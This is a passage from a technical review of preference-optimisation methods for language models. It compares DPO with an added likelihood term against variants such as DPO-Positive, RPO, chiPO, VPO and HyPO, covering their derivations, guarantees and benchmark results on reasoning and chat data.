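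The 2-point gain on ARC-Challenge could easily be due to chance. The test has 1,172 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.5 points if we treat their errors as independent. The gain also shrinks to 1.3 points against the better DPO run. On MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, the term's advantage over plain DPO is unlikely to be due to the choice of test questions, but the combined loss's 0.9-point lead over SFT could be. From the MATH results alone, one could reasonably conclude that nearly all of the improvement came from imitation.

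A more serious doubt is whether the DPO baseline was well tuned. Pang and colleagues describe tuning α and β for their own method but mention no separate search for plain DPO. The best β, learning rate and stopping point may well differ without the term, since nothing then keeps the likelihood of the chosen response from falling late in training. It is hard to say how much a separate search would have helped. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) includes plain DPO runs with three strengths of the KL penalty, from 0.01 to 0.5, and their GSM8K accuracy ranged only from 37.5% to 40.6%. If the range was similar for Llama 2, a badly chosen β would explain only a few of the 11 points.

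All the experiments also start from one model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, which solved barely half of GSM8K before training and so had a lot to gain from imitating its own correct solutions. A model that already solves most of the problems has less to gain, and a Qwen experiment on UltraFeedback, covered in a later section, suggests the opposite effect on GSM8K.

### DPO-Positive: a penalty only below the reference

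Pang and colleagues were not the first to see chosen responses lose probability. Among the earlier work they cite is *Smaug* (2024), in which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed a different remedy called DPO-Positive. It subtracts a penalty from the margin m, but only while the chosen response is less probable than under the reference policy:

$$L_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\left( m - \beta\lambda \max\left(0,\ \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_c \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

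The maximum is zero whenever the chosen response is at least as probable as it was under the reference policy, and the loss is then ordinary DPO. Otherwise, λ multiplies the shortfall in log-probability. In the invented pair from the first section, the chosen log-probability fell by 4, the rejected one fell by 12 and the margin was 0.8. With λ = 5 the penalty is 0.1 × 5 × 4 = 2, so the penalised margin is −1.2 and the loss is 1.46 instead of 0.37. The same change in log-probabilities therefore lowers the DPO loss but raises the DPO-Positive loss.

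The method was prompted by preference pairs that differ in only a few tokens, which are common in maths. Suppose two solutions are identical except that the chosen one has "6 × 7 = 42" and the rejected one has "6 × 7 = 48". The tokens before the differing number have the same probabilities in both solutions, so they cancel in the margin. The tokens after it are also the same but follow different contexts, so DPO raises the probability of each one in the chosen context and lowers it in the rejected one.

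These two pushes differ in size because the push on a token's logit is proportional to 1 minus its probability. If the next word has probability 0.95 after "42" and 0.85 after "48", DPO pushes its logit up by 0.05 units in the first context and down by 0.15 in the second. The contexts are nearly the same, so the network can hardly change the word's probability in one without changing it in the other. If both pushes act on the same weights, the net effect is −0.10, and the word becomes less likely even in the correct solution. Over a long solution, the combined effect of many such words can outweigh that of the one number DPO was supposed to teach.

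While the penalty is active, DPO-Positive multiplies the upward push on the chosen response by 1 + λ, but not the downward push on the rejected one. The extra push stops once the chosen response is back at its reference probability, whereas the ordinary likelihood term continues to push at any level. DPO-Positive should therefore distort the policy less when the chosen response is mediocre, but it also adds no extra push to raise a good response above its starting probability. If the gain on MATH came from raising responses above that level, as the curves suggest, DPO-Positive's penalty would have recovered little of it. Pang and colleagues did not include DPO-Positive in their comparison.

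### Later tests on reasoning

Two groups repeated the comparison on newer models in 2025, and neither found a benefit. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems from NuminaMath, a large collection. The group included three of Pang's co-authors and used the same weights as Pang, an α of 1 and a β of 0.1. Adding the term neither improved accuracy on validation problems nor slowed the loss of variety in the model's samples.

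Lanchantin and colleagues' explanation is that the chosen log-probabilities did not fall much in their runs in the first place. Their training differed from Pang's in how often the model wrote new solutions. Each round of Pang's training is offline, because all the samples come from the model as it was before the round began. Lanchantin and colleagues added the term only to online runs, which draw new samples at every step, and to semi-online runs, which refresh the sampling model at regular intervals. In their maths runs of both kinds, they also updated the reference policy during training.

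Fresh samples improved accuracy considerably in those experiments even without the term. Offline DPO raised accuracy on the 500-problem MATH subset from 47.4% to 53.7%, refreshing the sampling model every 100 steps raised it to 58.9%, and refreshing it at every step gave 58.7%. New samples and the likelihood term may both counteract the drift that sets in when a model trains for a long time on old pairs. If so, the term would add little once the samples are new. An offline run with the term would test this, but the experiments did not include one.

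They also noticed that a likelihood term averaged over tokens can raise the probability of short responses more than that of long ones. Short solutions were also more often correct at the start of their training, and some unstable runs without the term collapsed into extremely short answers. On such data, the term would add to an existing tendency towards short responses.

The other test started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model already specialised for mathematics. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran iterative DPO with a rule-based check of the answers, pairing the best and worst of several samples in each round. According to RLHFlow's *Online-DPO-R1*, the project's code repository, the model averaged 47.0% over five maths benchmarks without the term and 46.2% with it. This gap is too small to be evidence of harm, since one of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, and a single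 extra correct answer there raises the average by 0.7 points. But a gain close to Pang's 11 points would have been obvious.

RLHFlow's *Qwen2.5 7B DPO*, a model card from the same project, gives some indication of how much imitation helped this model. It reports the following averages for several training methods.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average over five benchmarks (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 30.2 |
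| Repeated SFT on its own correct answers | 44.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.0 |
| SFT warm-up only | 44.4 |
| SFT warm-up, then iterative DPO | 51.8 |
| PPO, a reinforcement-learning method | 51.8 |

The base model improved by 14.2 points when trained to imitate its own correct answers, so the chosen responses were good targets here too. But adding imitation to DPO gained nothing, whereas in Pang's results the two gains roughly added up, possibly because iterative DPO had already taught the model what it could learn from its own correct answers. An SFT stage before DPO did help, by 4.8 points, although in Pang's experiments it had made DPO worse on GSM8K and MATH.

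In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a variant of DPO that starts with more weight on raising the likelihood of the chosen response and gradually shifts it to lowering the likelihood of the rejected one. It beat standard DPO on chat win rates, averaged over three seeds. A constant α does roughly the reverse, since the likelihood term's share of the update grows during training. They did not test the DPO variant on reasoning, so for maths this result is only a reason to test an α that shrinks during training.

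Despite the null results, teaching material still presents the term as the remedy for DPO on reasoning tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, recommends it with equal weights of 1.0 for the two losses in the training library TRL. According to the guide, the chosen response may differ so much from the model's own writing that DPO does not teach the model to produce it. This explanation fits Pang's recipe poorly, because the model wrote most of the chosen responses itself.

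### Training on checked answers today

Reasoning models now mostly learn from checked answers through reinforcement learning, often with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of solutions to one problem, and a program marks them. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. With that division, if 2 of 8 solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one has an advantage of −0.58.

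GRPO therefore directly raises the probability of correct solutions without an added likelihood term. This effect is stronger on problems the model rarely solves and disappears when all the solutions in a group are correct, whereas the likelihood term would keep raising their probability. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that GRPO with checked answers amounts to a contrastive loss with adaptive weights, so it is fairly similar to DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. In Lanchantin and colleagues' maths experiments, GRPO and online DPO scored about the same.

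Recent recipes keep Pang's correctness check but change most of the rest of the method. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses correctness as the only reward, drops the KL penalty, and keeps only groups that contain at least one correct and one incorrect solution. *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025) describes a small model trained by distillation (training on a stronger model's solutions), then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checked answers. Its developers added the last stage because DPO on a fixed dataset cannot train the model on its new attempts.

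Whether training needs the incorrect solutions seems to depend on the model. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) compares GRPO with a version that learns only from positive examples, which is close to pure imitation of correct samples. Without the negative examples, the average score of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model dropped from 51.4 to 41.4, while the scores of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model barely changed.

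GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every sample is wrong, because all the advantages are zero. Pang and colleagues avoided this on GSM8K by adding the human-written solution to the set of correct responses. LUFFY and ReLIFT, two baselines in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, bring reasoning written by other models or people into reinforcement learning, so imitation is still useful where the model's own samples fall short.

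## Regularized Preference Optimization: the term as a guard against overestimated rewards

For most chat prompts no program can check the answer, so preference training has to rely on a reward estimated from preference pairs. Liu and colleagues derive the likelihood term as a guard against errors in that estimate. They look for a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward consistent with the data, and show that this objective can be rewritten as DPO plus the likelihood term. Their guarantee depends on an assumption about the reward model that neural networks generally do not satisfy. In their experiments, adding the term mostly improves results, but by small amounts.

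### Why a learned reward can be too high

Preference pairs provide evidence only about the kinds of responses they contain. Suppose all the pairs for one prompt compare a clear answer with a vague one, and none includes an answer in verse. A reward function that gives verse +3 then fits the pairs as well as one that gives it −3. If training settles on +3, the best policy under the learned reward writes verse, whether or not people like it. Researchers call it reward overoptimisation when the policy moves towards responses whose reward is overestimated, so that the estimated reward rises while the true quality falls.

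The KL penalty is a weak defence against overestimated rewards. The optimal policy for the penalised problem multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, before rescaling. At β = 0.1, a mistaken reward of +3 multiplies the probability by e³⁰, or about 10 trillion. A response that the reference policy produces once in a billion attempts can therefore end up with most of the probability. DPO has no separate reward model, but its formula for the optimal policy contains the same exponential, so it has the same weakness.

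### From a pessimistic reward to a likelihood term

Liu and colleagues start from an objective that scores each policy by its worst plausible reward function:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r}\ \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_b) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + L_{\text{fit}}(r)\Big\}$$

Here y is a response from the policy, y_b is a response from a baseline distribution, and L_fit is the reward function's average Bradley-Terry loss on the preference pairs. For each policy, the inner minimum finds the reward function that makes the policy look worst compared with the baseline while still fitting the pairs reasonably well. The outer maximum selects the policy that does best under its own worst-case reward function. A larger η allows reward functions that are less favourable to the policy but fit the pairs less well.

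For a policy that writes verse, the minimum uses a reward function that gives verse −3, since this doesn't raise L_fit. For a policy that writes clear answers, lowering their reward would contradict the preference pairs and raise L_fit. A policy identical to the baseline is also safe, because its expected reward gap to the baseline is zero under every reward function. The formula includes the baseline because preference pairs only identify differences in reward.

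Nobody can solve this objective directly for a language model, because every candidate policy would need its own search for the worst reward function. Three steps simplify the objective.

1. Swap the maximum and the minimum. The reward function now comes first, and the policy is the best response to it. This gives the same answer only under the assumption on the reward class discussed below.
2. Solve for the policy. For a fixed reward function r, the best policy is π_r = π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z_r, the same formula that DPO uses. Its expected reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z_r(x), so what remains is a minimisation over r of η(β log Z_r(x) − r(x, y_b)) + L_fit(r), averaged over prompts and baseline responses.
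3. Write the reward in terms of its policy. Since r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z_r, the two copies of β log Z_r cancel. The bracket becomes −β log π_r(y_b | x) plus a constant, and L_fit becomes the DPO loss.

The result is a loss on the policy alone:

$$L_{\text{RPO}} = L_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\beta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_b \mid x)\big]$$

Regularized Preference Optimization is DPO plus a likelihood term on baseline responses, weighted by ηβ. The term makes the method pessimistic about rewards because a policy's probabilities sum to one. For example, a reward function that greatly overrates verse implies a policy that writes mostly verse, which leaves very little probability for baseline responses that aren't verse. The likelihood term penalises that policy, and therefore also the reward function that implies it.

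### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem compares the learned policy π̂ with any other policy π, measured by the expected true reward J. Just before Liu and colleagues fix the values of η and β, their proof reaches the following bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{(1+e^{R})^4\,C^2}{8}\,\eta\ +\ \frac{3D}{\eta N}\ +\ \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

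N is the number of preference pairs and rewards lie between 0 and R. D measures the size of the reward class (the logarithm of its covering number divided by δ). The first part grows with η, because more pessimism permits reward functions that fit the data less well. The second comes from noise in the labels and shrinks with more data. The third comes from the KL penalty.

C is the coverage coefficient. Write Δ_r for a reward function's error on the gap between two responses, meaning the true gap minus the gap under r. Then

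$$C = \max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\ y_b\sim\text{baseline}}\big[\Delta_r(x,y,y_b)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\Delta_r(x,y_1,y_2)^2\big]}}\right\}$$

The numerator is the amount by which r underrates π compared with the baseline, and the denominator is the typical size of r's errors on the dataset's pairs. C is large when some reward function is nearly right on the data but badly wrong about π. If verse were the best answer, C would be infinite for a policy that writes verse, because a reward function could be completely wrong about verse without any error on the pairs. The theorem would then give no guarantee relative to that policy, but it still guarantees that π̂ will be nearly as good as a policy that writes clear answers, even if the data don't cover verse. This is a partial coverage condition, meaning that the dataset must cover the policy used for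 comparison but not every policy the model might drift towards.

If the data cover π, a reward function that is wrong about π must also be wrong about some pairs in the dataset. In the proof, this error lowers the policy's apparent reward in proportion to the error's size, but worsens the fit roughly in proportion to the square of that size. The worst-case reward function therefore cannot be very wrong about a well-covered policy.

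Liu and colleagues set

$$\eta = \frac{1}{(1+e^{R})^2}\sqrt{\frac{24D}{N}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}$$

and all three parts of the bound then shrink like 1/√N, so four times as many pairs halve the guaranteed gap.

The bound gives little information about any particular training run. With R = 1, C = 1 and 60,000 pairs, the first two parts add up to about 0.07√D. Since true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if D is below about 210. Standard bounds on D for a neural network grow with the number of parameters, which here is about seven billion. The theorem is more useful as a guide to how the gap and the weights should scale.

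It also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the reward class contains the true reward. Swapping the maximum and minimum further requires the class to be what Liu and colleagues call convex-like. This means that for any two reward functions in the class and any mixing proportion, the class contains a third whose objective is no higher than the weighted average of the other two's objectives, for every policy. Reward functions that are linear in a fixed set of features satisfy this, because a weighted average of two of them is also linear in those features. This argument doesn't carry over to neural networks of a fixed size, because an average of two is generally not a network of that size.

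### How the weight should change with the amount of data

Since η and β are both proportional to 1/√N, the mixing weight ηβ should shrink like 1/N. The weight of a Bayesian prior relative to the average loss per example shrinks in the same way as examples accumulate. By this reasoning, a weight tuned on 6,000 pairs should fall by a factor of ten when the dataset grows to 60,000. If β stays fixed, as it usually does in practice, only η shrinks, and the weight falls by a factor of about three.

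Published recipes rarely adjust the weight in this way. Liu and colleagues used η = 0.005 to train on two datasets of very different sizes. They took their β values from the Alignment Handbook, a public collection of training recipes, and apparently used 0.01 for the larger dataset and 0.05 for the smaller one.

| | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset | Reduction used | Reduction in the theorem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
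| Preference pairs | about 7,000 | about 60,000 | – | – |
| η | 0.005 | 0.005 | none | 2.9 times |
| β | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 times | 2.9 times |
| Mixing weight ηβ | 0.00025 | 0.00005 | 5 times | 8.6 times |

The combined weight fell with more data only because the Handbook's β did. A constant η also means that the first part of the bound does not shrink as data is added. With R = 1, C = 1 and η = 0.005, it stays at 0.12. The bound is only an upper limit, so the actual loss from a constant η could be much smaller.

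The theorem cannot be used to calculate the weight, because nobody knows R, C or D for a real dataset and model. But it suggests retuning the weight when the dataset grows, and starting the search from a lower value.

### Which responses to imitate

The derivation allows the likelihood term to use any baseline distribution that the preference data cover, not only the chosen responses. The baseline enters the theorem only through C, so the theorem does not show that the chosen responses are the best baseline. Liu and colleagues used the chosen responses in their experiments and mention the initial model's own responses as an alternative.

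When the term uses the chosen responses, it adds almost no computation, because DPO already calculates their log-probabilities. The coverage condition then requires the chosen responses to cover the policy used for comparison. If the model could write better answers than any of the chosen ones, the guarantee does not imply that training will reach that level. The dataset must also contain comparisons in which both responses resemble chosen ones. Liu and colleagues argue that this holds when the two responses in a pair are of similar quality, since either could then have won. The argument is weaker for datasets that pair an excellent response with a very poor one.

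If the term used samples from the reference policy instead of the chosen responses, it would act as a second KL penalty with its arguments reversed, because the average of −log π(y | x) over such samples equals KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant. It would penalise the policy for giving little probability to responses the reference policy often generates. In the earlier example where the unlabelled third response was the best, this baseline would protect that response, whereas training on the chosen responses lowers its probability. It would also protect poor responses that the reference policy often generates, and it requires generating extra samples.

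Some RLHF methods add an imitation loss on pretraining text, known as the PTX loss. Liu and colleagues distinguish their term from the PTX loss by where the data come from. Pretraining text can help a model keep its general abilities, but their argument doesn't apply to that text unless the preference data also cover it.

### Experiments on Zephyr models

Liu and colleagues tested the loss by repeating the training of two public chat models, Zephyr-beta and Zephyr-gemma, each with about seven billion parameters. Zephyr-beta starts from a fine-tuned Mistral model and trains for one epoch (one pass through the data) on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with about 60,000 prompts. Zephyr-gemma starts from a fine-tuned Gemma model and trains for two epochs on Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K, a mixture of public preference datasets. The runs with and without the term used the same β, learning rate and batch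 size. The team chose η on the test split of the training data and evaluated the models on other prompts from that split.

GPT-4 compared the models' answers on 150 of these prompts. The model trained with the term beat plain DPO 56% to 44% for Zephyr-beta and 54% to 46% for Zephyr-gemma. With 150 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 4 points, so chance could explain either result. The scores below are from two public benchmarks. GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10 in MT-Bench and compares them with its own in AlpacaEval 2.

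| Model | Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-beta | None (starting model) | 5.09 | 7.19 | 4.69 |
| Zephyr-beta | Original release, DPO | 7.20 | 13.20 | 10.99 |
| Zephyr-beta | DPO | 7.28 | 21.15 | 17.27 |
| Zephyr-beta | DPO with the likelihood term | 7.38 | 23.28 | 21.01 |
| Zephyr-gemma | None (starting model) | 7.27 | 8.35 | 4.61 |
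| Zephyr-gemma | Original release, DPO | 7.72 | 14.78 | 12.14 |
| Zephyr-gemma | DPO | 7.69 | 15.36 | 13.69 |
| Zephyr-gemma | DPO with the likelihood term | 7.92 | 15.51 | 13.85 |

The likelihood term improved every score, but most of the improvement over the starting model came from DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the term added about 0.15 points for Zephyr-gemma, or roughly one question out of 805. For Zephyr-beta it added 3.7 points, or 2.1 after controlling for length, so longer answers may account for part of the gain. The original Zephyr-beta also used DPO, yet its length-controlled score was 8 points lower than that of Liu and colleagues' DPO run. Other training details therefore mattered far more than the likelihood term. All the reported runs used a single random seed.

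A separate theoretical result covers new prompts, such as those in the benchmarks. The guaranteed gap to the best policy grows by a factor of at most the largest ratio of a prompt's probability in the new distribution to its probability in the training distribution. To argue that this ratio is modest, Liu and colleagues converted each prompt into 1,536 numbers with an OpenAI embedding model and plotted the prompts along the two directions in which the training prompts vary most. The benchmark prompts fell within the region of the training prompts. This is weak support, because two sets of points can overlap in two dimensions and still be far apart in the other 1,534.

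#### Maths and coding

They trained the Gemma model again with different software for the maths, science and coding benchmarks. This time they averaged the likelihood term over tokens and gave it a coefficient of 0.2, and β was apparently 0.5. The scores are percentages. MBPP is a set of short Python problems, and the "Plus" version tests the programs more strictly.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MBPP | MBPP Plus |
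| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 45.4 | 75.0 | 45.8 | 50.3 | 44.2 |
| DPO | 45.3 | 75.7 | 50.0 | 54.2 | 43.9 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 49.9 | 79.1 | 49.8 | 54.2 | 46.3 |

Plain DPO gained nothing on GSM8K, while the term added 4.6 points, more than twice the standard error of the difference. The training pairs came from general preference data, not from solutions with checked answers, so the benefit on reasoning may not be limited to Pang and colleagues' procedure. The term made almost no difference on ARC-Challenge or standard MBPP.

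#### The log-probability curves

In both chat runs, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell steadily under plain DPO and stayed notably higher with the term. Liu and colleagues treat the fall as a sign of overoptimisation, in which a poorly covered response with too high an implicit reward gains probability and the chosen responses lose it. But the term directly raises the probability of chosen responses, so it should keep their log-probability higher whether or not this explanation is right. A more direct test would compare the implicit reward of newly generated responses with people's ratings of them, but the experiments don't include one.

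It is also surprising that such a small weight had a visible effect. With η = 0.005 multiplied by β, the term's push on the chosen log-probability is one hundredth of DPO's at the start of training. If the code instead used 0.005 as the whole coefficient, the term would match DPO's initial push for Zephyr-beta and reach a fifth of it for Zephyr-gemma, which would explain the curves more easily. Anyone copying the setting should check which coefficient the code uses.

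### A case where the guarantee fails

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the likelihood term can fail to protect against overestimated rewards when the reward class is not convex. They construct a problem with two prompts, four possible responses and two candidate reward functions, one true and one false. The failure occurs on the second prompt.

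| Response | True reward | False reward | Reference probability | Probability if n = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| a₁ | 1 | 0 | 1/(2n) | 0.0005 |
| a₂ | 0 | 1 | 1/(2n) | 0.0005 |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0.499 |

The reference policy generates n pairs for labelling. The probability that none of them contains a₁ or a₂ is at least 6% (about 14% for n = 1,000). In that case, the data fit both reward functions equally well. The two reward functions have different optimal policies, but both policies have the same DPO loss, and each response in the data has the same probability under both, so the likelihood term cannot distinguish between them. This is true for any mixing weight, and would remain true if the term used the chosen responses instead of reference samples.

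Suppose training ends up with the false reward function. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the optimal policy for that function writes a₂ about 96% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.02 on this prompt. A policy that always writes a₀ would earn 0.5. The data cover that policy very well, since it never gives a response more than twice its reference probability. A guarantee based on partial coverage should therefore have ruled out such a loss.

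Adding the average of the two reward functions to the class shows why convexity matters. The average gives a₁ and a₂ a reward of 0.5 each, and its optimal policy produces a₀ 99.8% of the time. Since a₀ makes up about half of the reference samples, this policy has the same DPO loss as the other two but a much better likelihood. The likelihood term would select it, and the problem would disappear. Without the average, the problem arises only when the maximum and minimum are swapped. The original objective avoids it by fixing the policy before the reward function, because a policy that produces mostly a₂ scores poorly under the true reward function.

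Raising β makes the policy more cautious about a₂, but it causes a loss on the construction's other prompt, where the policy makes too little use of a small reward difference that the data support. For β up to 1/(2 log n), Huang and colleagues show a loss of at least 1/16 compared with always writing a₀. For larger β, the loss is at least of order 1/log n, and halving this bound requires squaring the number of pairs.

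The counterexample shows that the theorem cannot be extended to neural networks just by dropping the convexity assumption. It doesn't show that the likelihood term fails in practice, because a real network can represent far more than two reward functions, including many that are close to averages of others.

### Changing the penalty instead

Huang and colleagues propose a different remedy, called χPO, which changes the way DPO measures distance from the reference policy. DPO's margin uses the logarithm of the probability ratio z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). χPO uses

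$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

The logarithm dominates when the ratio z is small, so the two methods behave similarly until z is large enough for the added z term to dominate. A response that has become 100 times more probable has log z = 4.6 but φ(z) = 104.6, so a χPO policy reaches the same implicit reward with a much smaller rise in probability. Ratios for whole responses can be very large, so χPO also clips the margin.

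The new function corresponds to adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. The χ² divergence grows with the average of z under the policy, whereas KL grows with the average of log z. Up to constant factors, the optimal policy can multiply a response's reference probability by at most 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are 21 and 485 million. In the counterexample, a limit of 21 would keep a₂ near 1%.

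χPO's guarantee doesn't need a convex class, only one that contains the optimal policy for the new penalty and has bounded implicit rewards. Its coverage coefficient is the average ratio π/π_ref under the comparison policy. Choosing the best of eight reference samples gives a ratio of at most 8, so χPO can compete with that policy given a moderate amount of data. A policy that always writes one particular long answer can have an astronomically large coefficient. In this respect Liu and colleagues' coefficient can be more favourable, because it takes into account how a reward model generalises from one response to similar ones. Huang and colleagues also assume that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, which is not the case for many public preference datasets.

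### The opposite sign in online training

Pessimism makes sense when the dataset is fixed, because no new label will correct the policy if an overestimated reward leads it to write verse. In online training, people or a reward model label fresh samples from the policy, so the same mistake leads to comparisons that include verse, and the overestimate does limited harm. An underestimate can last indefinitely because the policy never tries the response.

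Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, cover both settings with one method, VPO. They add the reward function's value, meaning the best result a policy could achieve under it, to the usual fit on the preference pairs. A sign determines whether the fit favours reward functions with a low value (pessimism) or a high one (optimism). In Liu and colleagues' derivation this value is β log Z_r, and measuring it against a baseline gives the likelihood term. The general loss is therefore

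$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - s\,\eta\beta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(y_b\mid x)\big]$$

The loss raises the probability of baseline responses when s = +1. When s = −1, it lowers that probability, which pushes the policy to try other responses. Cen and colleagues give guarantees for both online and offline training. According to Huang and colleagues, the offline analysis assumes linear reward functions, so it meets the convexity condition that neural networks generally do not meet.

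*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces XPO, an online method that adds such an optimistic term to DPO. Its guarantee holds for general policy classes, with no convexity condition. Huang and colleagues find it surprising that reversing the sign removes the need for that condition. The derivation above suggests that this is because the optimistic objective is maximised over both policies and plausible reward functions, and the order of two maximisations can always be swapped, whereas the pessimistic version requires swapping a maximum with a minimum.

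In practice, the best sign for the likelihood term depends on how soon new labels can correct a mistake. Iterative methods such as Pang and colleagues' fall between offline and online training because they collect new samples only between rounds. The case for a positive term is strongest when the rounds are long. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the term brought no benefit in their online maths runs, which fits this reasoning, although they explain the result differently.

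## UltraFeedback: how the mixing weight affects preference accuracy and win rates

On chat data, a small likelihood term has little effect, but a large one can greatly lower the win rate. In the most direct test, the best of five weights raised a Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate by 1.8 points over plain DPO, and its accuracy in ordering held-out pairs by only 0.4 points. In ORPO, whose likelihood term is much stronger relative to its preference loss, removing the term nearly doubled the win rate.

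Most of these experiments use UltraFeedback, in which other models wrote the responses and GPT-4 scored them. The data are therefore off-policy, and the chosen response is only the one that GPT-4 scored higher.

### Five weights on Llama 3

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, tested the likelihood term as a baseline for their own method, HyPO. They fine-tuned the Llama-3-8B base model on about 200,000 chat conversations, then trained it for one epoch on UltraFeedback. They tried mixing weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, but report results only for 0.03, which scored best on AlpacaEval 2.

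| Training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Held-out pairs ordered correctly by plain log-probability (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 55.9 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, weight 0.03 | 26.1 | 21.9 | 56.3 |
| HyPO | 28.8 | 28.5 | 60.4 |

The 1.8-point gain is probably an overestimate, because Yuan and colleagues chose the weight on the same benchmark they report. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for the length-controlled win rate of similar Llama models. If all five weights were equally good and their errors were independent, the best of the five would still score about 1 point above their average. The true gain could easily be below 1 point.

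The length-controlled win rate rose while the raw rate stayed at 21.9%, which suggests that the answers became shorter. But in the RPO experiments on Zephyr-beta, the raw rate rose more than the length-controlled rate, which suggests that the term made chat answers longer.

### What a weight of 0.03 amounts to

Yuan and colleagues stopped the sweep at 0.5 because the weighted likelihood term was then about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, and they wanted the term to be a regulariser, not the main training signal. The paper doesn't state whether their code divides the term by response length, but it probably does, since a sum over all the tokens in a typical response would be much larger than the initial DPO loss, even at a weight of 0.5.

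The printed formula for the likelihood loss, −log π(y_c | x), is a sum over tokens, but the code almost certainly averages over them. DPO's loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. If half of the likelihood loss equals 0.69, the full likelihood loss is about 1.39. A sum of 1.39 would mean the model gives the whole chosen response a probability of 25%, which is impossible in practice for a typical chat answer of a few hundred tokens. An average of 1.39 per token is ordinary and corresponds to a typical token probability of 25%.

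Two terms with equal losses can still influence training differently, because the strength of DPO's push also depends on β. Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.01 when they compared DPO with HyPO, and the run with the likelihood term probably used the same value. On a 200-token response, DPO then pushes the chosen log-probability up with an initial strength of 0.005, and the likelihood term adds the weight divided by 200. At these values, the ratio of the two equals the weight, so the likelihood term starts at 3% of DPO's strength for a weight of 0.03 and at 50% for a weight of 0.5.

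The figure of about 10% in Pang and colleagues' maths recipe corresponds to a weight of 0.1 in this sweep. That strength came with a large gain on GSM8K, but on UltraFeedback it did no better than a weight of 0.03.

At 0.03, the best weight in the sweep, the likelihood term would outweigh the DPO term only above a margin of about 4.2. With β = 0.01, the two log-ratios would have to differ by about 420 to reach that margin, which is unlikely in a single pass over the data. The DPO term should therefore dominate for the whole run, so it is not surprising that the results resemble plain DPO's.

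### Why preference accuracy barely moved

A likelihood term pushes up the chosen response equally whether or not the model already orders the pair correctly. A rise of only 0.4 points in preference accuracy is consistent with this and with Chen and colleagues' earlier results on imitation and ranking accuracy. If the validation set has 2,000 pairs, the rise amounts to eight more correctly ordered pairs.

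HyPO raised accuracy by 4.5 points because it changes how DPO treats the pairs the model gets wrong. Yuan and colleagues trace DPO's low accuracy to "premature satisfaction" on pairs where the reference policy prefers the rejected response. DPO measures improvement relative to the reference, so its training signal weakens once the policy is less wrong than the reference, even if the policy still prefers the rejected response.

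HyPO treats the reference policy as neutral on such pairs. Write Δ for the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's, under the policy or the reference policy:

$$L_{\text{HyPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\Delta_{\text{policy}} - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big)$$

In the invented pair from the first section, the reference policy favours the rejected response by 10 units and the trained policy still favours it by 2. The factor that scales DPO's gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.31. HyPO's factor is 0.55 at this point and stays above 0.5 until the policy favours the chosen response. When the reference policy favours the chosen response, the two losses are identical.

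This affects a large share of the data. Yuan and colleagues computed Δ under three Llama 3 models on UltraFeedback's training pairs. Even the best of the three, which had already gone through preference training, ranked the rejected response above the chosen one in about 45% of pairs.

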